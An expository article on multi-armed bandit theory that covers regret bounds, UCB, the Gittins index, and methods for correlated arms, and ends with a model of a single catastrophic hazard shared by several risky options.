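# Bandit problems with correlated arms and catastrophic outcomes

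## The bandit problem and the two assumptions behind its guarantees

A multi-armed bandit problem models repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser must learn by trying them. In each round a player pulls one of several arms and receives a random reward. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. William Thompson studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where a doctor has to treat the next patient while still learning which treatment works. Herbert Robbins gave it its modern form in 1952. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) lists advertisement placement, packet routing and computer Go among its later uses.

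With some simple rules, losses from ignorance grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. No rule can improve on that rate, and one version of the problem has an exactly optimal solution. These unusually strong results rest on two assumptions. The first is that pulling one arm gives no information about the others, which is false for a set of drugs that share one possibly toxic ingredient. The second is that later rewards can make up for the damage from any pull, which is false for a test that can destroy the laboratory.

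### Regret and the UCB rule

In the standard stochastic problem there are K arms. Arm i pays rewards between 0 and 1 from a fixed distribution with an unknown mean μᵢ, and the player sees only the reward of the arm just pulled. Write μ* for the largest mean and Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ for the gap of arm i. Regret is the expected reward lost by comparison with pulling the best arm in every round. Each pull of arm i costs Δᵢ on average, so

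regret after n rounds = sum over arms of Δᵢ × (expected number of pulls of arm i).

Keeping regret low therefore means limiting pulls of inferior arms, especially those with large gaps. The first goal is sublinear regret, where the average loss per round goes to zero. According to *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Robbins's 1952 rule achieved this for two arms.

Regret grows linearly if the player pulls each arm once and from then on always takes the arm with the best average so far. Suppose arm A pays 1 with probability 0.6, arm B pays 1 with probability 0.4, and both otherwise pay 0. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, A fails on its first pull and B succeeds. B's average then stays above zero while A's stays at zero, so the player never pulls A again. Ganesh (2019) makes this argument in *Multi-armed Bandits*. With these numbers, the expected regret is at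 least 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032 per round, or 32,000 over a million rounds.

The remedy is to add to each average an allowance for how little the player knows. Tze Leung Lai and Robbins introduced the idea in 1985, and the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule now in common use follows a 2002 version by Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer. The player first pulls every arm once. After each later round t, the player computes an index for every arm,

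index = average reward so far + √(α ln t / 2m),

where m is the number of times the player has pulled that arm and α is a constant that sets how cautious the allowance is. The player then pulls the arm with the highest index. The second term, the bonus, shrinks as pulls of the arm accumulate and creeps up while the arm sits idle.

Take α = 3 and suppose that after 100 rounds A has 48 successes in 80 pulls and B has 7 in 20. The averages are 0.60 and 0.35, and the bonuses are 0.29 and 0.59. The indices are therefore 0.89 for A and 0.94 for B, so the player pulls B despite its lower average. If that pull fails, B's index drops to 0.91, which is still above A's. After a second failure it is 0.88, and the player goes back to A. If A keeps succeeding at its usual rate, B's index overtakes A's again after about eight more rounds.

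Why does this keep regret low? Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a short proof. Suppose the player pulls an inferior arm i in some round t. Then at least one of the following must be true:

- The index of the best arm has fallen to its true mean or below.
- The average of arm i exceeds its true mean by at least the bonus.
- The player has pulled arm i fewer than 2α ln n / Δᵢ² times, so its bonus may still be wider than half the gap.

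If all three were false, the best arm's index would lie above μ*, arm i's index would lie below it, and the player would not have chosen arm i. Lack of data, the last case, can account for at most 2α ln n / Δᵢ² pulls. The other cases are estimation errors, and Hoeffding's inequality makes them rare. For the average of m independent rewards between 0 and 1, the probability of missing the true mean by more than x in a given direction is at most e^(−2mx²). Setting x equal to the bonus turns this into t^(−α). The player may have pulled the arm any number of times up to t, and adding over those possibilities gives t^(1−α). For α above 2, the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite however long play lasts. The result is

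regret ≤ sum over inferior arms of (2α ln n / Δᵢ + α/(α − 2)).

With α = 3 and a gap of 0.2, the bound is about 279 after 10,000 rounds and 417 after a million, by which point a player stuck on the worse arm would have lost 200,000. The bound is uninformative early on. At 1,000 rounds it is 210, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 200. It also applies only to the average loss over many runs. The probability that a single run of UCB has a loss proportional to the number of rounds, n, falls only as a power of n, and this is essentially the best that a rule can achieve without knowing n in advance.

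### Why every inferior arm still needs pulls

One might hope for a rule that drops arm B for good once the evidence against it is strong. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no generally reliable rule can do so. Their theorem concerns rules that do well on every instance, in the sense that the expected number of pulls of any inferior arm grows more slowly than every positive power of n, whatever the true means. For rewards of 0 or 1, any such rule satisfies, as n grows,

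regret / ln n ≥ sum over inferior arms of Δᵢ / kl(μᵢ, μ*) in the limit.

Here kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly data from a coin with success rate p rule out the rate q. For means of 0.4 and 0.6 it is 0.081, so the player must pull the worse arm about 12.3 ln n times, or roughly 114 times in 10,000 rounds and 170 times in a million.

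The proof compares two worlds. In the first, B is worse than A. In the second, A is unchanged but B is slightly better than A, so a reliable rule has to pull B almost all the time. Pulls of A look the same in both worlds, so the player can only distinguish them by pulling B. It takes about ln n / kl pulls of B to make the chance of a mistake low enough for a horizon of n rounds. A player who gave up on B sooner would lose slightly less in the first world but an amount close to n in the second. The number of pulls required grows with n because a player who wrongly gives up on B loses reward in every remaining round.

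UCB has the right rate, but the simple proof above gives a poor constant, 30 ln n in the example compared with the lower bound of 2.5 ln n. Most of the difference comes from the proof being loose. Sharper analyses of the same rule allow α close to 1 and reduce the 30 to about 2.5. KL-UCB, a variant that builds its index from the divergence itself, comes arbitrarily close to the Lai–Robbins constant.

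The logarithmic Lai–Robbins expression is an unreliable guide to UCB's regret when the arms are nearly equal. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) puts the threshold for K arms and n rounds at a gap of about √(K ln n / n), measured in units of the noise, which is about 0.04 with two arms and 10,000 rounds. At or below that gap, the expression can be arbitrarily far from UCB's regret. UCB still has a worst-case guarantee that its regret is at most of order √(nK ln n), whatever the gaps, and no rule can guarantee better than order √(nK).

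### The Gittins index

The Bayesian version of the problem starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown means, which the player updates after each reward. A reward t rounds ahead has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. The player tries to maximize the expected discounted total. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe the standard case of coins with unknown bias. Two numbers, a and b, represent the player's belief about one coin. The predicted chance of heads is a/(a + b). Heads raises a by one, and tails raises b by one.

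*The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (Wang, 2023) repeats Peter Whittle's story that Allied analysts in the Second World War found the bandit problem so draining that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. In the 1970s, John Gittins showed that the problem splits into one small calculation per arm, although an exact plan had seemed to require working through every combination of beliefs about all the arms at once.

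The calculation compares the arm with a single alternative, a fixed income of λ per round that the player may switch to at any time. The Gittins index is the value of λ at which the two options are equally good; below it, pulling the arm is better. It equals the highest ratio, over all rules for when to stop, of expected discounted reward before stopping to expected discounted number of rounds before stopping. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, interprets it as the price per round that a rational player should be willing to pay for the right to use the arm and quit at will.

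Suppose γ = 0.9 and an arm either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability. Its expected reward is 0.5 per pull, but one pull reveals what it always pays, and the player quits only if that is 0. The discounted reward is then ½ × 10 = 5, the discounted time is ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5, and the index is 5/5.5, about 0.91. The player should therefore try this arm even when another guarantees 0.9 every round.

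The index theorem states that a policy is optimal if and only if it always pulls an arm whose current index is highest. Its conditions are strict:

- The player pulls one arm per round, and every arm left alone stays exactly as it was.
- Each arm moves from state to state by a Markov process, meaning that its present state contains everything relevant to its future, and the player knows the transition probabilities. In the Bayesian problem the state is the current belief, and the prior supplies the probabilities.
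- The arms are independent. In the form given by Yao (2006), in *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process*, the prior is a product with one factor for each arm.
- Discounting is geometric, with the same factor γ below 1 in every round, and play has no final round.
- Rewards have a uniform bound. A weaker condition, which *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023) uses, is that the expected discounted sum of the rewards' absolute values is finite.

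Scully and Terenin also allow problems without discounting, provided that every arm is certain to reach an end state if pulled repeatedly and that the expected total absolute reward along the way is finite. They call the optimality statement "rather fragile". For example, the index rule is no longer exactly optimal with a fixed number of undiscounted rounds. It can still be a good rule, since Lattimore proved that a finite-horizon version for normally distributed rewards has regret of the same order as UCB's.

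The independence assumption can be relaxed slightly. Wang drops the Markov condition and replaces independence with conditional independence, so the arms may depend on a shared history as long as they are independent of one another once the player knows that history. This extension does not cover a common cause that is still hidden, which is why the index fails when one unknown danger threatens all the risky arms.

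### Where the two assumptions enter

Under the independence assumption, learning about one arm does not change the player's beliefs about the others. In Bayesian terms, the prior is a product over arms. Without a prior, the corresponding assumption is that every combination of arm distributions is possible, so knowing arm A's distribution exactly does not rule out any distribution for arm B.

In UCB, the independence assumption enters where the player computes the index. The average and the count m for arm i come only from pulls of arm i, and the player ignores data from the other arms. This loses nothing when the arms are independent, but when they are correlated it wastes information, sometimes a great deal of it. The regret bound holds in both cases. Ganesh lists independence across arms among the hypotheses, but the argument applies Hoeffding's inequality to one arm at a time and then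 adds up probabilities, and both steps remain valid when the arms are correlated.

The optimality results depend more heavily on the arms being independent. The Lai–Robbins proof changes arm B while leaving arm A unchanged, which is possible only if the two can vary separately. If a change in B also affected the rewards from A, the player could learn about B by pulling A, without losing reward by pulling B, and the lower bound in this form would no longer apply. The Gittins theorem is affected more directly, because it requires the player's beliefs about an arm to stay fixed until that arm is pulled, and pulling one correlated arm changes beliefs about the others.

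The second assumption, recoverability, is that rewards are bounded, or at least have bounded means, and that play always continues. UCB relies on this from the opening rounds, when the player pulls every arm once without knowing anything about it. That is harmless if a bad pull loses the player at most 1. Bounded rewards also justify using Hoeffding's inequality to show that estimation errors are rare. The last step of the proof multiplies the number of pulls of each inferior arm by its gap, which gives a finite total only if the gap is finite.

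The bound on individual rewards can be relaxed. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that a UCB-type rule keeps essentially the same regret when rewards have only finite variance, if the player replaces the plain average with an estimate less sensitive to extreme values. The bound on the means cannot be relaxed in the same way, because if an arm's mean can be arbitrarily low, pulling it once can add more regret than any fixed guarantee allows.

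Continued play matters because the proof assumes that the player can correct mistakes. It counts pulls of inferior arms up to round n, which presumes that the game lasts that long. If one of those pulls ends the game at round s, the player loses μ* in each of the remaining n − s rounds, and regret is linear in n. Trial and error can't solve this problem, since a reliable rule pulls every inferior arm repeatedly.

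Regret can even stay low after such a loss, depending on the benchmark. In the adversarial version of the problem, an opponent sets the rewards, still between 0 and 1, and a randomized rule named Exp3 keeps regret below √(2nK ln K). Regret here compares the player with the best single arm on the rewards the opponent set during actual play. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that when the opponent reacts to the player's choices, a player who had stuck to one arm might have faced different rewards. If an early mistake makes every arm give zero reward from then on, no arm does better than another in the remaining rounds, so measured regret stays close to zero although the player has lost almost everything.

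## How pulling one arm can inform about another

Arms can depend on one another in two ways. Their rewards may move together within a round, as when rain cuts sales at every stall in a market, or their mean rewards may depend on a common unknown quantity, as when several drugs share an ingredient of unknown strength. A link between means can speed up learning even for a player who sees only the reward of the arm just pulled. Rewards that only move together within a round don't help such a player unless the player already knows something about the pattern.

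### Rewards that move together

Suppose the rewards of all the arms are drawn together each round from the same joint distribution, independently of earlier rounds, and the player sees only the reward of the arm pulled. Whatever happened before, the probabilities for that reward depend only on the pulled arm's own distribution. If the arms were instead independent of one another, with each keeping its own reward distribution, every sequence of pulls and rewards would have the same probability under any rule the player follows. The expected number of pulls of each arm and the expected regret would therefore also be the same.

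Suppose arm A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.4. Exactly one of them might pay in every round, or B might pay only in rounds when A pays too. Someone who sees one reward per round can't distinguish these two cases. But a player who knew in advance that exactly one arm pays in every round would learn about both arms from every pull, because this dependence makes the two means add up to 1.

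UCB's regret bound still holds when arms are correlated, so *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) can apply UCB to arms that are overlapping mixtures of earlier arms. Correlation can make a difference when the player sees more than one reward per round. *Covariance-adapting algorithm for semi-bandits with application to sparse rewards* (2026) studies semi-bandits, where the player picks a set of arms and sees the reward of each one. It gives a rule that adapts to the correlations between these rewards and provably learns faster. Hints are less useful, since *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (2026) proves that a player who can ask for the best arm in k of the T rounds can still have regret of order √(T − k) with two correlated arms.

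### The Graves–Lai bound

In a structured bandit, the player knows the set of possible parameters and, for each arm i, a function μᵢ(θ) that gives the arm's mean reward under parameter θ. The player does not know which θ is true. The ordinary bandit is the special case in which θ is the list of means and each mean can vary freely.

The Lai–Robbins lower bound depends on that freedom. In 1997 Todd Graves and Tze Leung Lai found the corresponding bound for structured problems. Combes, Magureanu and Proutiere (2017), in *Minimal Exploration in Structured Stochastic Bandits*, state it for the same class of reliable rules as before. As n grows,

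regret / ln n ≥ C(θ) in the limit,

where C(θ) is the smallest possible value of

sum over arms of η(i) × Δᵢ,

subject to η(i) ≥ 0 for every arm and, for every confusing parameter λ,

sum over arms of η(i) × KLᵢ(θ, λ) ≥ 1.

The numbers η(i) describe an exploration plan in which the player pulls arm i about η(i) ln n times. The quantity to minimize is the plan's regret, and pulls of the best arm add none because its gap is zero. KLᵢ(θ, λ), the divergence between arm i's reward distributions under θ and under λ, measures the evidence one pull of arm i provides against λ when θ is true.

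A parameter λ is confusing if the arm that is best under θ has the same reward distribution under λ, but a different arm is best under λ. Without the first condition, the player could rule out λ without regret by pulling the arm that is best under θ, and without the second, mistaking one parameter for the other would do no harm. Each confusing parameter adds one constraint: the plan's pulls must provide at least ln n of evidence against it, for the same reason as in the Lai–Robbins proof.

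When the arms are unrelated, the player has to consider parameters that raise one inferior arm above the best and leave everything else unchanged. Only pulls of that arm provide evidence against such a parameter, so its constraint reduces to η(i) ≥ 1/kl(μᵢ, μ*), which is the Lai–Robbins bound. Structure reduces the exploration needed because one pull can count towards many constraints. With Lipschitz rewards, an arm can be the best only if the arms close to it are also fairly good, so poor results from its neighbours are evidence that it isn't the best. If the arms lie along a line and their means rise to a single peak and then fall, the peak's two neighbours are the only inferior arms whose pulls must grow like ln n, so with 100 arms the player can pull at least 97 of them far less often.

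The plan with the least regret may use arms that no one would choose for their rewards. Jun and Zhang (2020), in *Crush Optimism with Pessimism*, give an example with many ordinary arms and a few "cheating" arms whose low means encode the number of the best arm in binary. Suppose there are 1,024 ordinary arms. One has mean 1 and the rest have mean 0.99, but any one of the rest might instead have mean 1.01. Ten cheating arms have mean 0 or 0.5, and the noise has variance 1. Testing the ordinary arms one by one adds about 51,000 ln n to the regret, while identifying the best arm from the cheating arms adds at most 80 ln n. UCB and similar rules never pull the cheating arms, because they pull the arm with the highest plausible mean, which is never a cheating arm.

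Combes and colleagues therefore designed a rule, OSSB, that attains the lower bound without relying on optimism. In each round the player solves the minimization problem with the current averages in place of the true means. If every arm has been pulled as often as the solution requires, the player pulls the arm with the best average. Otherwise the player pulls the arm furthest behind its target, or the least-pulled arm if that one has fallen too far behind. These forced pulls keep all the estimates accurate.

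The minimization problem can be hard to solve because it may have infinitely many constraints. Réveillard and Combes (2025), in *Multimodal Bandits*, found the first practical method for solving it when the mean rewards have several peaks. They assume that the arms are the nodes of a known tree, such as a line, and that the number of peaks has a known limit. Even on a line of 100 arms with at most five peaks, the set of confusing parameters splits into at least 100,000 convex pieces. Their algorithm uses a grid of values and dynamic programming to avoid searching these pieces one by one.

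They also show that checking only the neighbours of known peaks is no longer optimal. For example, suppose five arms in a line have means 1, 2, 4, 2 and 3, and at most two peaks are allowed. The first arm could have a mean of 4 if the smaller peak on the right were not a peak. If the player has rarely pulled the first arm, this can be the hardest alternative to rule out, even though that arm is next to neither peak.

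C(θ) describes performance only in the very long run. Jun and Zhang show that even a player who knows the true means and follows the optimal plan can suffer linear regret in the worst case. The plan starts with informative arms, and if these give low rewards and the horizon is short, the player may spend most of the game on them.

### When regret stops growing

If no parameter is confusing, C(θ) is zero. The player can then confirm which arm is best by pulling that arm, and total regret may stay below a fixed limit however long play lasts. This is bounded regret. Lattimore and Munos (2014), in *Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits*, prove explicit limits for a rule they call UCB-S. In each round t the player takes three steps:

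1. Compute each arm's average reward and put an interval around it, with a width proportional to √(ln t / m), where m is the number of pulls of that arm.
2. Keep every parameter θ for which all the means μᵢ(θ) lie inside their intervals.
3. Find the highest mean that any arm has under any of the remaining parameters, and pull that arm.

Regret under UCB-S is always at most of order ln n. It is bounded if, for some ε > 0, the best arm remains the best under every parameter that puts its mean within ε of the true value. The proof first shows that each inferior arm is pulled only about ln n times, so the best arm gets nearly all the pulls and its confidence interval eventually becomes narrower than ε. From then on, that arm is the best under every remaining parameter unless some arm's interval has missed its true mean, and the total expected regret from such misses is finite. For small ε, total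 regret is roughly of order ln(1/ε)/Δᵢ summed over the inferior arms.

Consider two arms with means θ and −θ and normal noise of variance 1. A reward from the second arm, with its sign reversed, is as informative about θ as a reward from the first. The player can average all the data this way, then pull the first arm if the average is positive and the second if it is negative. After t rounds, the chance that the sign is wrong is at most ½e^(−tθ²/2), and each wrong choice adds 2|θ| to the expected regret. Adding over all rounds gives a regret of at most about 2/|θ|, or 20 when θ is 0.1. If the arms were unrelated, any reliable rule would have a regret of about 10 ln n over n rounds in the long run, which is 138 for a million rounds. Lattimore and Munos prove that even with the link, no algorithm can keep regret below 1/(8|θ|) at both θ and −θ.

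When one arm is safe and uninformative, whether regret stays bounded depends on which arm is better. Lattimore and Munos describe a company that decides each week whether to buy a new kind of advertising. Not buying has a known return of 0, and buying has an unknown mean return θ. If θ is positive, buying is the better arm and every purchase adds information, so regret stays bounded, at order ln(1/θ)/θ. If θ is negative, not buying is better, but it gives no information about θ. The company can't rule out a positive θ without buying, so it has to keep buying advertising that it believes to be a bad deal.

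With θ = −0.1 and noise of variance 1, the Graves–Lai bound requires about 200 ln n purchases at an average loss of 0.1 each. Over a million weeks, that is roughly 2,760 purchases and a total loss of 276. A better algorithm can't avoid this, because Lattimore and Munos prove that if a rule keeps regret below some fixed R when the risky arm is worth −Δ, its regret is at least (nΔ/2)e^(−4ΔR) − R when the arm is worth Δ. This lower bound grows linearly with n.

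In some borderline problems, no parameter is strictly confusing, but some come arbitrarily close. Suppose the first arm is worth 0 and the second −1 when θ ≤ 0, and the first is worth −θ and the second 0 when θ > 0. If θ ≤ 0, the first arm's average will settle at 0, but no finite amount of data from it rules out a tiny positive θ. UCB-S keeps testing the second arm and has logarithmic regret. Lattimore and Munos found a rule for this problem that favours the first arm while the evidence is unclear and has bounded regret. Their result contradicts an earlier impossibility claim.

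OSSB can't achieve bounded regret because its forced pulls never end. Jun and Zhang's rule, CROP, avoids forced pulls when the set of possible parameters is finite. The player chooses a plausible parameter under which the best arm's expected reward is low, and pulls the arms that would be informative if that parameter were true. The results eliminate either that parameter or the more optimistic ones. CROP's regret is within a constant factor of the Graves–Lai bound in the long run, and is bounded whenever no parameter is confusing.

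### Pseudo-rewards and C-UCB

A structured bandit requires exact formulas for the arms' mean rewards, which people seldom have. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Correlated Arms* (Gupta, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2019) makes a weaker assumption, that the player knows upper bounds called pseudo-rewards. The pseudo-reward s(B, A, r) is an upper bound on the expected reward of arm B given that arm A's reward in the same round is r.

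These limits describe how the arms' rewards are related, so one arm's rewards can be used to learn about another arm's mean. In the long run, the average of s(B, A, r) over A's rewards is at least the mean of B. Pulling A can therefore show that B is not worth trying, even if B has never been pulled.

C-UCB applies this idea in three steps in each round t, with K arms:

1. List the arms that have had at least t/K pulls. Among these, find the arm with the highest average reward, the current leader.
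2. For every arm, compute its average pseudo-reward from the data of each listed arm, and take the lowest of these as an estimated upper limit on its mean. Set the arm aside for this round if the limit is below the leader's average.
3. Apply ordinary UCB to the leader and the arms that remain.

The player repeats the screening in every round, so an arm set aside now can return later. Step 1 uses only arms with many pulls because the noisy averages of arms with few pulls could wrongly exclude the best arm.

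Suppose arms A and B each pay 0 or 1. The player knows that B's expected reward is at most 0.7 when A pays 0 and at most 0.4 when A pays 1. If A's mean is 0.6, B's average pseudo-reward is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52, which is below 0.6, so data from A alone are eventually enough to reject B. Now suppose B is the better arm, with a mean of 0.5 to A's 0.4, and A's expected reward is known to be at most 0.8 when B pays 0 and at most 0.5 when B pays 1. A's average pseudo-reward is then 0.65, which is above 0.5, so data from B can't rule out A and the player has to keep testing A.

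Gupta and colleagues call an arm competitive if its expected pseudo-reward, calculated from the best arm's rewards, is at least the best arm's mean. Otherwise the arm is non-competitive. The best arm itself counts as competitive. If C arms are competitive, the regret of C-UCB is at most

(C − 1) × (a term of order ln n) + a constant.

Each competitive but inferior arm gets at most about 8 ln n / Δᵢ² pulls, much as under UCB. The number of pulls of a non-competitive arm stays below a fixed limit, because the algorithm collects data on the best arm in nearly every round and the chance of a screening error falls quickly. If the best arm is the only competitive one, regret is bounded.

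But the fixed limit can be very large. In the example where A is best, the margin that excludes B is 0.08, and the first term alone in the proved limit on pulls of B is about 233,000. UCB's comparable limit for a gap of 0.2 is about 2,760 pulls over a million rounds. So the theorem alone is no reason to expect C-UCB to do better than UCB at realistic horizons. In simulations of the same example, however, C-UCB's regret leveled off while UCB's kept growing.

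The evidence from real data comes from recommendation tests on ratings from 1 to 5. Gupta and colleagues split the MovieLens film ratings and the Goodreads book ratings in half, estimated pseudo-rewards from the users who had rated the most items, and tested the rules on the other users. To imitate incomplete knowledge, they replaced some pseudo-rewards with the maximum rating of 5 or added a safety margin to them.

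| Task | Arms | Change to the pseudo-rewards | Competitive arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best film genre | 18 | 25%, 50% or 70% replaced by 5 | 4, 11 or 13 |
| Best film | 50 | 0.1, 0.4 or 0.6 added | 6, 24 or 39 |
| Best poetry book | 25 | 10% or 30% replaced by 5, and 0.1 added to the rest | 8 or 11 |

C-UCB had lower regret than UCB in all of these tests. With only 10% of the data used for estimation, it still did better in most of them, but with a margin of 0.6 it was no better than UCB. The genre test used averages as upper limits, without any margin, so some limits may have been too low. The results therefore show that rough limits can work in conditions that the regret theorem does not cover.

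Gupta and colleagues also prove that, in one version of the model, logarithmic regret is unavoidable when more than one arm is competitive. In that version, a hidden variable such as a user's age changes from round to round, and the player knows the range of rewards each arm can give for each value of the variable. *Cascading Bandits with Noisy Observations* (2026) applies the same three steps to a problem in which each arm is a whole shortlist of options.

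### Clusters and one-way links

Sometimes pulling an arm informs about only some of the others. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Dependent Arms* (Singh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides M arms into K known clusters. Each cluster has its own unknown parameter, and the reward distributions of its arms are known functions of that parameter. The player uses all pulls in a cluster to estimate a range of plausible values for its parameter, then gives each arm an index equal to the highest mean it could have within that range. Regret over n pulls grows as K ln n, compared with M ln n for UCB, and no reliable rule can do better than order (K − 1) ln n.

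The rate K ln n treats cluster size as a constant. The explicit bound in Singh and colleagues' 2020 preprint has a factor that increases with the number of arms in the largest cluster, so the proved saving is less clear for a few very large clusters. In simulations with 40 arms in three clusters, their rule clearly beat UCB. Their theorem also requires that if two parameter values give one arm in a cluster different reward distributions, they do so for every other arm in that cluster. A safe arm with a known reward of 0 therefore can't be in the same cluster as a risky arm, because the safe arm's reward is the same for every parameter value.

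*Clus-UCB* (Gore and Chaporkar, 2025) assumes that the mean rewards of the arms in each cluster differ by less than a known width β. It needs no formulas for the rewards. If an arm had mean q, every other arm in its cluster would have a mean above q − β, so poor results from those arms are evidence against a mean as high as q. Clus-UCB scores each arm by the highest q that the combined evidence does not rule out.

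The reduction in regret can be small. One of their simulations has two clusters of width 0.02, one with means 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42 and the other with means 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62. By their lower-bound formula, the weak cluster must add about 2.7 ln n to the regret, down from 7.0 ln n for unrelated arms. But the best cluster adds about 71 ln n in both cases, because knowing that its arms are similar does not help the player find the best one, so the total falls by only about 6%. Clusters help most when many arms belong to weak clusters and the best arm is easy to distinguish from the other arms in its cluster.

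One arm can also inform about another without the reverse being true. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) studies equipment replaced at fixed intervals, with each possible interval as an arm. Each trial of a longer interval also gives a sample of every shorter one, but a trial of a short interval doesn't show what would have happened later. Intervals shorter than the best one therefore need only a bounded number of direct trials, while longer ones need a number that grows like ln n.

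### When the assumed link is wrong

Bounded regret is possible because the player eventually stops pulling inferior arms. If the assumed link between the arms is false, those pulls may be the ones that would reveal the mistake. Suppose the player believes that two arms have means θ and −θ, when their means are actually 0.1 and 0.3. After many pulls of the first arm, its average settles near 0.1. The player concludes that the second arm's mean is −0.1 and sees no reason to try it. The data from the first arm fit the false model, so they don't reveal the error. The player loses 0.2 in every round, while UCB would have found the better arm.

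Pseudo-rewards tolerate errors better, but only when the limits are too high. This leads to some extra exploration, and if every limit equals the maximum reward, C-UCB becomes ordinary UCB. A limit that is too low can exclude the best arm. In the earlier example, B is best with mean 0.5 and A has mean 0.4. If the player wrongly believes that B's expected reward is at most 0.4 when A pays 0 and at most 0.3 when A pays 1, B's average pseudo-reward is 0.36. Once A has had most of the pulls and its average is close to 0.4, the screening step excludes B in every round.

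Cluster widths work in a similar way. Gore and Chaporkar find that Clus-UCB remains reliable if every width is too large. Setting the width of a weak cluster too small does no harm and can reduce regret. But if the width of the best cluster is too small, poor results from its weaker arms count too heavily against its best arm, and regret can become linear. The player doesn't know in advance which cluster is best, so it is safest to choose generous widths for all of them.

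The player can't simply learn the link between arms during play. Gupta and colleagues note that learning how rewards move together requires samples from several arms at once, so they rely on surveys or expert knowledge. Gore and Chaporkar point out that any ordinary bandit problem fits some set of cluster widths, so a player who had to allow for every width would have no structure to exploit.

### Why losses must still be recoverable

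All these methods reduce the number of harmful pulls, but none guarantees zero, and even a bounded number is no protection if the first one can end the game. The rules for clustered arms begin by pulling every arm once. OSSB keeps returning to the least-pulled arm. C-UCB gives any unpulled arm an infinite index, so the player tries it as soon as it passes the screening step.

The Graves–Lai problem shows when structure could help with a dangerous arm. Each pull adds the arm's gap to the regret, so as the dangerous arm's gap grows, the plan with the least regret shifts towards other arms that provide the same evidence. If two arms have means θ and −θ, a player could learn everything about one by pulling the other. But if a confusing parameter differs from the truth only in the dangerous arm, only pulls of that arm count towards its constraint, and a reliable rule has to pull it however large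 the loss. A safe arm with a known reward provides no evidence about a risky arm, or about a danger common to all the risky arms, so the player has to pull a risky arm to learn about either.

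## One unknown danger common to all risky arms

Five laboratory procedures might all use the same modified virus and be harmless unless that virus can spread through the air. The safe arm is to leave the virus alone, but nobody can learn from doing so whether it spreads this way. Running any of the five procedures would test this, but could also start an outbreak.

The simplest model of a shared hazard has two states of the world. In the good state, no arm ever causes a disaster. In the bad state, which has prior probability p, each pull of any risky arm causes a disaster with probability λ, independently of earlier pulls. *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk* (Pitsuwan, 2022) uses this structure for a single risky technology and calls λ its fragility.

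In the good state, n pulls are certain to pass without a disaster. In the bad state, they do so with probability (1 − λ)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the player's belief in the bad state after n uneventful pulls is

p(1 − λ)ⁿ / (p(1 − λ)ⁿ + 1 − p).

Only the total number of risky pulls matters, however the player divides them among the arms. Each uneventful pull multiplies the odds of the bad state by 1 − λ, and a single disaster raises the player's belief in that state to 1.

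Pitsuwan proves that a planner who cares about all generations should follow a threshold rule. If the initial belief in the bad state is above the threshold, the planner never uses the technology. If it is below, the planner uses the technology until a catastrophe happens, because every uneventful use gives the planner more reason to use it again.

Suppose a single player has discount factor γ, the safe arm yields 0, a risky pull yields s, a disaster causes a loss of D, and the player switches to the safe arm for good after a disaster. Pulling the risky arm until a disaster is worth s/(1 − γ) in the good state and (s − λD)/(1 − γ(1 − λ)) in the bad state. With s = 0.01, λ = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and D = 1, these values are 1 and −0.67, so the player should start if p is below about 60%. Someone who considered only the next pull would require p to be below 20%. The value of information raises the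 threshold, since a few pulls with an expected loss may lead to a long run of gains. If D is 100, the threshold falls to 1.2%, and it approaches zero as D grows.

### One danger or five

Suppose p = 0.1, λ = 0.05, and the player wants to pull each of five risky arms ten times. We can compare the shared hazard with five independent dangers, where each arm has its own 10% chance of being dangerous.

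| | Shared hazard | Independent dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that every risky arm is dangerous, before any pulls | 10% | 0.001% |
| Chance of a disaster during the 50 pulls | 9.2% | 18.5% |
| Belief that a given arm is dangerous after 50 uneventful pulls | 0.8% | 6.2% |

With a shared hazard, all 50 pulls are evidence about every arm. The chance of surviving them all in the bad state is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, and the formula gives a 0.8% chance that the arms are dangerous. With independent dangers, only an arm's own ten pulls are evidence about it, and a dangerous arm has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, chance of producing no catastrophe in those pulls. The difference is greater for a sixth arm that the player has never pulled, which would have a 0.8% chance of being dangerous with a shared hazard but still 10% with independent dangers.

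The expected number of dangerous arms is one half in both cases. Independent dangers make a disaster during testing more likely because the chance that at least one of the five arms is dangerous is 41%, compared with 10% for the shared hazard.

A shared hazard removes the protection that a variety of risky arms normally gives. If the dangers of five risky arms are independent, the player can be almost certain that at least one arm is harmless, and surviving an accident on one arm doesn't make the other four any more likely to be dangerous. With a shared hazard, either all five arms are dangerous or none are, so the same accident shows that they all are and leaves the player with only the safe arm.

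If a single disaster is fatal, spreading pulls across several arms does not protect the player during testing, even when the arms' dangers are independent. In that case, fifty pulls of one arm carry a 9.2% risk of disaster, and spreading them over five arms doubles it. If the arms share one hazard, the risk is 9.2% however the player spreads the pulls.

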